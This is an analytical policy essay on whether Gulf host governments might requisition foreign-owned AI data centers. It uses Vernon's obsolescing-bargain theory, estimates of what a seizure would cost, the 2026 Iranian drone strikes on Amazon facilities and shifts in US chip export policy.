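In the 1960s and 1970s many governments took over foreign-owned mines and oil fields or forced the owners to accept worse terms. The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon explained this pattern in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay* and called it the "obsolescing bargain". Before a company invests, the host needs its money and skill, and the company can still go elsewhere, so it gets good terms. Once the company has dug a mine, it can't move it. By then the host also knows that the mine makes money and has learned something about running it. The host can then demand higher taxes, a share of the business or all of it.

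The owner of an AI data center cannot move the building, the power connection or the cooling system. It could ship the chips out, but a host at war could stop that with an export ban, as Russia did with the leased airliners.

The rest of the comparison with mines is weaker, because a mine can stay valuable for decades while AI chips become outdated in a few years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that computing equipment accounts for the large majority of a data center's capital cost. Replacing the chips therefore means repeating most of the investment, which the company can refuse to do. The host's bargaining power rises when the chips arrive and falls as they age.

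Much of the planned investment in the Gulf has also not happened yet. Atalan's *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* gives 2026 as the planned opening date for the first 200 megawatts, or 4 percent, of the five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus. A government that seized this first part would put the other 96 percent at risk. It would have less to lose if the campus were nearly finished.

Vernon's theory also assumes that the foreigner supplies the capital. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) reports that under many Gulf agreements the host state provides the capital to persuade American companies to build. A government that seized such a site would already have paid for most of it, so it would gain mainly the operator's control. As an investor or landlord, it could also ask for computing time, which would be easier than seizing the site.

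### Warnings about seizure and leverage

In the essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, expected companies to build computing clusters worth trillions of dollars before 2030 and thought they might use them to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He argued that these clusters should be in the United States or closely allied democracies. If companies built them in the Middle East, he feared that "dictatorships" there might steal the model weights, or physically seize the data centers to build and run AGI themselves "when the AGI race gets hot". He thought even an unspoken threat to do so would give them influence. He compared making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting an AGI data center abroad to storing nuclear weapons there.

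Aschenbrenner mentions seizure only briefly and does not explain how a host would build AGI on the seized chips. The host would need researchers, and it would have trouble training a large model on a cluster whose failed parts it could not replace. The UAE would find it especially hard to keep researchers. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with more than 90 percent in Israel. Foreign specialists could leave. The government could use martial law to assign tasks to those who stayed, but it is hard to force people to do original research.

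He is more convincing about motive. A government that believed AGI was months away might value a few months of computing more than any future investment, and the usual commercial reasons for restraint would then no longer deter a seizure.

Brookings is more concerned about leverage than seizure, and its August 2026 paper does not discuss outright requisition. Brookings warns that host states might gain "structural leverage" over American decisions if much of the American AI industry came to depend on sites abroad. Host states could use that leverage in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis, and moving the computing elsewhere would be expensive for the United States. Brookings compares this dependence, with reservations, to the world's dependence on Taiwan's chip factories, and adds that the United States might have to promise to defend the sites. It also lists the risks of theft, sabotage, covert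 access, and local laws that could compel a company to disclose data or change its operations.

While relations are reasonably good, a host is more likely to threaten a shutdown or seizure as leverage than to carry out a seizure. It can repeat the threat, but it can seize only once, and afterwards the operator has much less reason to bargain.

### What a host would put at risk

Gulf states depend on the United States for advanced chips, the software that runs on them, and much of their defense. CSIS calls the relationship "asymmetric interdependence". Washington wants the Gulf's energy and capital to help American companies expand quickly, while Gulf states need American technology to build economies that rely less on oil. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* predicted that the 2025 deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia would make both countries more reliant on American hardware and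 software if Washington enforced tight security rules.

China offers a partial alternative to American supplies. According to CSIS, Chinese chips are less advanced, but China doesn't tightly control their export and leads in open models. A Gulf state that lost American supplies could therefore still use AI, but would have to accept slower hardware and rebuild much of its software.

The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said in May 2026 that his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. He was speaking to an American audience, and the US government controlled exports of the chips his country wanted. Just Security cites Gulf investments that suggest some hedging. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has put more money into a data center near Paris for the French AI company Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing firm.

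American military help would be the hardest thing to replace during a war, because the Gulf states rely heavily on American-made air defenses. According to Soliman, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May, of which 403 got through. A government that seized a data center would risk its supply of interceptors, which is worth far more to it. Britain made a similar calculation in 1914, when it needed Chilean nitrate for explosives and bought Chile's unfinished battleship instead of seizing it.

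Seizure could also disrupt the host's own services. Abu Dhabi residents use the TAMM platform for health care, car registration and other government business. According to CSIS, the Emirati company G42 developed it with Microsoft and OpenAI. If the government took over an American company's data center and the company cut off its systems in response, ordinary Emiratis might be among the first affected.

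A host usually has easier ways than seizure to get computing in an emergency. It can ask the operator to put government work first, rent more capacity, or use chips that local companies already own. The operator has good reasons to agree, since the government is often its customer, business partner and regulator. Atalan proposes that Gulf governments treat AI campuses as critical infrastructure, like ports and airports, with emergency plans and backup capacity in neighboring countries. Such plans could settle in advance whose work would come first in a war, which would give the government less reason to requisition anything.

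### The price of six months

If a host took a 100-megawatt site for six months and then returned it, the operator would lose about $1.2 billion in revenue, based on the nearly $200 million a month in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model. The loss in profit would be smaller, particularly if the host paid for electricity and staff.

In the same model, opening an American site six months late costs only $353 million, because the delay mostly postpones revenue. A requisition would cost the owner more, because the chips would age while the host used them. If the host kept the site permanently, the owner could claim far more than six months' revenue, since a comparable American site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life in the model.

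A government that rented the whole site at market prices would also pay about $1.2 billion for six months. Requisition would therefore save money only if the government paid less than the market price or delayed payment, which many of the governments that took ships did. A government willing to pay full compensation might still requisition the site if the operator refused to sell, or if other customers had already booked the capacity.

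The table compares these sums with some of the investment that a seizure in the UAE could endanger.

| Item | Amount | Source or calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' revenue from a 100-megawatt site | $1.2 billion | Phillips-Robins and colleagues' monthly figure × 6 |
| Lifetime value of a comparable American site | About $10 billion | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Microsoft's investment in the UAE through 2029 | $15.2 billion | Atalan |
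| One gigawatt of AI computing | $30–50 billion | Soliman |
| The full five-gigawatt campus | $150–250 billion | Soliman's figure × 5 |

These figures exaggerate what the UAE would lose. Microsoft has already spent part of its $15.2 billion, and Gulf funds may supply much of the money for the campus. Most of the spending also goes on imported equipment, so a host loses less than a dollar of benefit for each dollar a foreign company decides not to spend.

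If the country gained ten cents from each dollar invested, to take an illustrative rate, losing an investment the size of Microsoft's would cost it about $1.5 billion, and losing the whole campus $15–25 billion. At that rate, seizing one site would be a bad bargain if it frightened off even one large investor for good. The consultancy DGA Group's *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers* (2026) estimates that a trillion dollars in American-Gulf deals is at stake, but it doesn't break the total down, so the figure is of little use for this comparison.

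The calculation also assumes that computing is worth its market price to the host. A government that expected to lose a war without it would value it much more highly, just as the American army valued the liner Vaterland far above what its German owners could have earned from it in port.

### Iran strikes the data centers

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against several Gulf states as well as its attackers. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, something hit an Amazon data center in the UAE and started a fire. Amazon at first referred only to "objects", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. A day later it confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon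 Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and accused Amazon of supporting the American military.

Amazon divides its computing in each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centers that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, which the usual backup plans had not allowed for. One zone in Bahrain was also impaired. Customers who wanted copies of their data outside the region had to arrange their own. Amazon told affected customers to restore their systems from those copies and send their traffic out of the Middle East.

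A strike in April damaged Amazon's operation in Bahrain again, and debris from an interception slightly damaged an Oracle building in Dubai. The Revolutionary Guards also threatened the Stargate campus. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again.

Repairs have taken much longer than the first reports suggested. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reports that at the end of April, Amazon told customers to expect several more months of disruption and said billing was still suspended. On 15 September, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) adds that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment and working with the authorities in both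 countries, but did not say when service would be fully restored.

### What the host governments did

The fire department was the first government agency to take control of any part of a data center during the war. As an ordinary safety measure, it cut the power to Amazon's burning data center in the UAE, including the generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

The UAE's most important decision was to let banks move some sensitive data abroad, which Emirati rules normally forbid. Several of the largest banks, including First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, relied on Amazon's cloud for internal systems and customer services, according to Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities*. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reported on 10 March that the central bank had issued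 short-term certificates allowing the transfers. The other Gulf states had not relaxed their rules in the same way by then.

Bank executives told Unlock Blockchain that the central bank was deciding each request separately and had not named any preferred countries. It was also considering requests from banks whose systems still worked but which wanted a backup abroad.

Bahrain's government had lost some of its own services. On 24 March The Peninsula carried an AFP report that the government's online portal was unavailable. Amazon said it was working with local authorities and helping customers move to its servers elsewhere. A government in this position might have wanted first claim on any computing that still worked in the country.

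Reports of the strikes and their aftermath mention no order to requisition foreign-operated computing in either country. Nor do they mention an order requiring operators to put government work first or keep their equipment in the country. A government could have given such instructions privately, and an operator might have followed them without telling anyone. A physical takeover of a site would have been much harder to hide.

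Meanwhile, the operators moved work out of the Gulf. By September, most of Amazon's affected customers had resumed operations in other regions. Atalan reports that Amazon and Microsoft looked at sending work from Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Oman to India and Singapore. Within a couple of weeks, Indian data center companies received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts, equal to five of the 100-megawatt sites. Much of this demand may not have led to contracts, but it shows that customers wanted to move their work elsewhere.

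### Why the hosts had little reason to seize

The Gulf episode is weak evidence of what a hostile host would do. The UAE and Bahrain were American partners under attack by a common enemy, and seizing an American company's equipment would have endangered the help they needed. But partnership does not fully explain why they didn't seize it. In 1917 the United States took ships ordered by Britain, an ally that needed American help too badly to push its protest very far, whereas in 2026 the hosts depended more on the United States than it did on them.

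The Gulf states also had little to gain from seizure. Iran had wrecked some of the computing equipment they might have wanted, and Amazon knew best how to repair it. Emirati banks and Bahraini ministries were already Amazon customers, so restoring service would help them more than taking the machines. The damaged sites were cloud data centers that stored files and ran banking applications, whereas the warnings about seizure mostly concern very large AI clusters. The largest such cluster in the region, Stargate UAE, was still under construction.

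The location of the sites also mattered. A government at war in 1914 could send a seized battleship wherever it was needed, but a data center within range of Iranian drones cannot be moved. The UAE's banks were safer with their data in another country, so the central bank relaxed the rules that kept it at home. A host beyond the enemy's reach might have held on to the computing instead.

The war made Gulf countries less attractive places to build, which gave their governments another reason to treat operators well. Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked the UAE and the United States as the two best of ten countries for the owner of a new data center, mainly because projects there started up fastest. Before the war, projects took about 22 months to start up in the UAE, compared with 24 in the United States. A wartime delay of a year and a half would push the UAE to fourth place.

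A later calculation in Just Security, using the same model, shows that less than that would put the UAE behind the United States. It assumes a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs excluding computing equipment, and yearly war insurance of 0.5 percent of the capital cost. In Vernon's framework, investors who had not yet built could ask for better terms than before the war, and a government trying to win them back could hardly seize what others had built.

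Some investors were staying. Soliman reports that Brookfield, a large investment firm, confirmed its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Most big American technology companies said little about their plans. Gulf officials told Soliman they would not slow down, but they had good reason to project confidence during a war.

A harder test of whether a host would seize an AI cluster would come in a country that had fallen out with Washington, had a large, undamaged cluster on its soil, and could not buy enough computing elsewhere. None of these conditions held in the Gulf in March 2026.

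### Washington changes direction

American export policy affects both what a host could seize and whether it would need to. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to many countries. But exporters still needed a license for each sale to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and approvals came slowly. The licenses granted in late 2025 covered only enough chips for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year but had received only a first batch by July 2026.

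By the early summer of 2026, Emirati leaders were openly frustrated with the United States over the war and the delayed chips. They did not seize anything, and they benefited from waiting. A rule published on 14 July put the UAE in the same export category as longstanding NATO allies and lifted the restrictions on advanced chips. G42 can now buy them without the security conditions that the Commerce Department attached to earlier shipments, according to Just Security. Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment.

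The rule makes seizure less tempting for the UAE, because a government that can buy chips has less need to take them. But it also weakens one of the protections foreign operators had. Chips imported under the new rule need no American license, so the Emirati army would probably not violate license conditions by taking them over. Washington could still restore the restrictions in response. Just Security criticizes the administration for asking so little in return and suggests that a later administration might reverse the decision. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a mostly American-owned company. If that happens, much of the computing capacity that Emiratis now own would become foreign-owned.

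On 20 November President Trump threatened to push American companies in the opposite direction, telling reporters that the United States would put "a tremendous tax" on companies that build data centers in other countries. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said he would not allow a proposed data center in Finland to go ahead. He gave no tax rate or starting date, did not say which companies would pay, and admitted that he had not yet told his officials.

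Trump explained that "China will take all of them", which could mean that China would win the business or gain control of the sites. He also wanted the data centers built in the United States, where many communities have turned against them. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) notes that anger over data centers and electricity prices had just helped elect Democrats who promised to restrict the centers. The day before Trump spoke, the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. Ten days later, *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) argued for partnerships with other countries instead.

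Trump's threat is hard to reconcile with the July rule, which makes it easier to build large AI data centers in the UAE. But if Washington let Emirati companies buy American chips freely while taxing American companies for building abroad, local owners would hold more of the Gulf's computing. The tax might not apply to Stargate UAE, where G42 is the builder and the American companies are operators. A host government that needed computing in a war could then turn to its own companies, and would have fewer foreign-owned data centers to seize.
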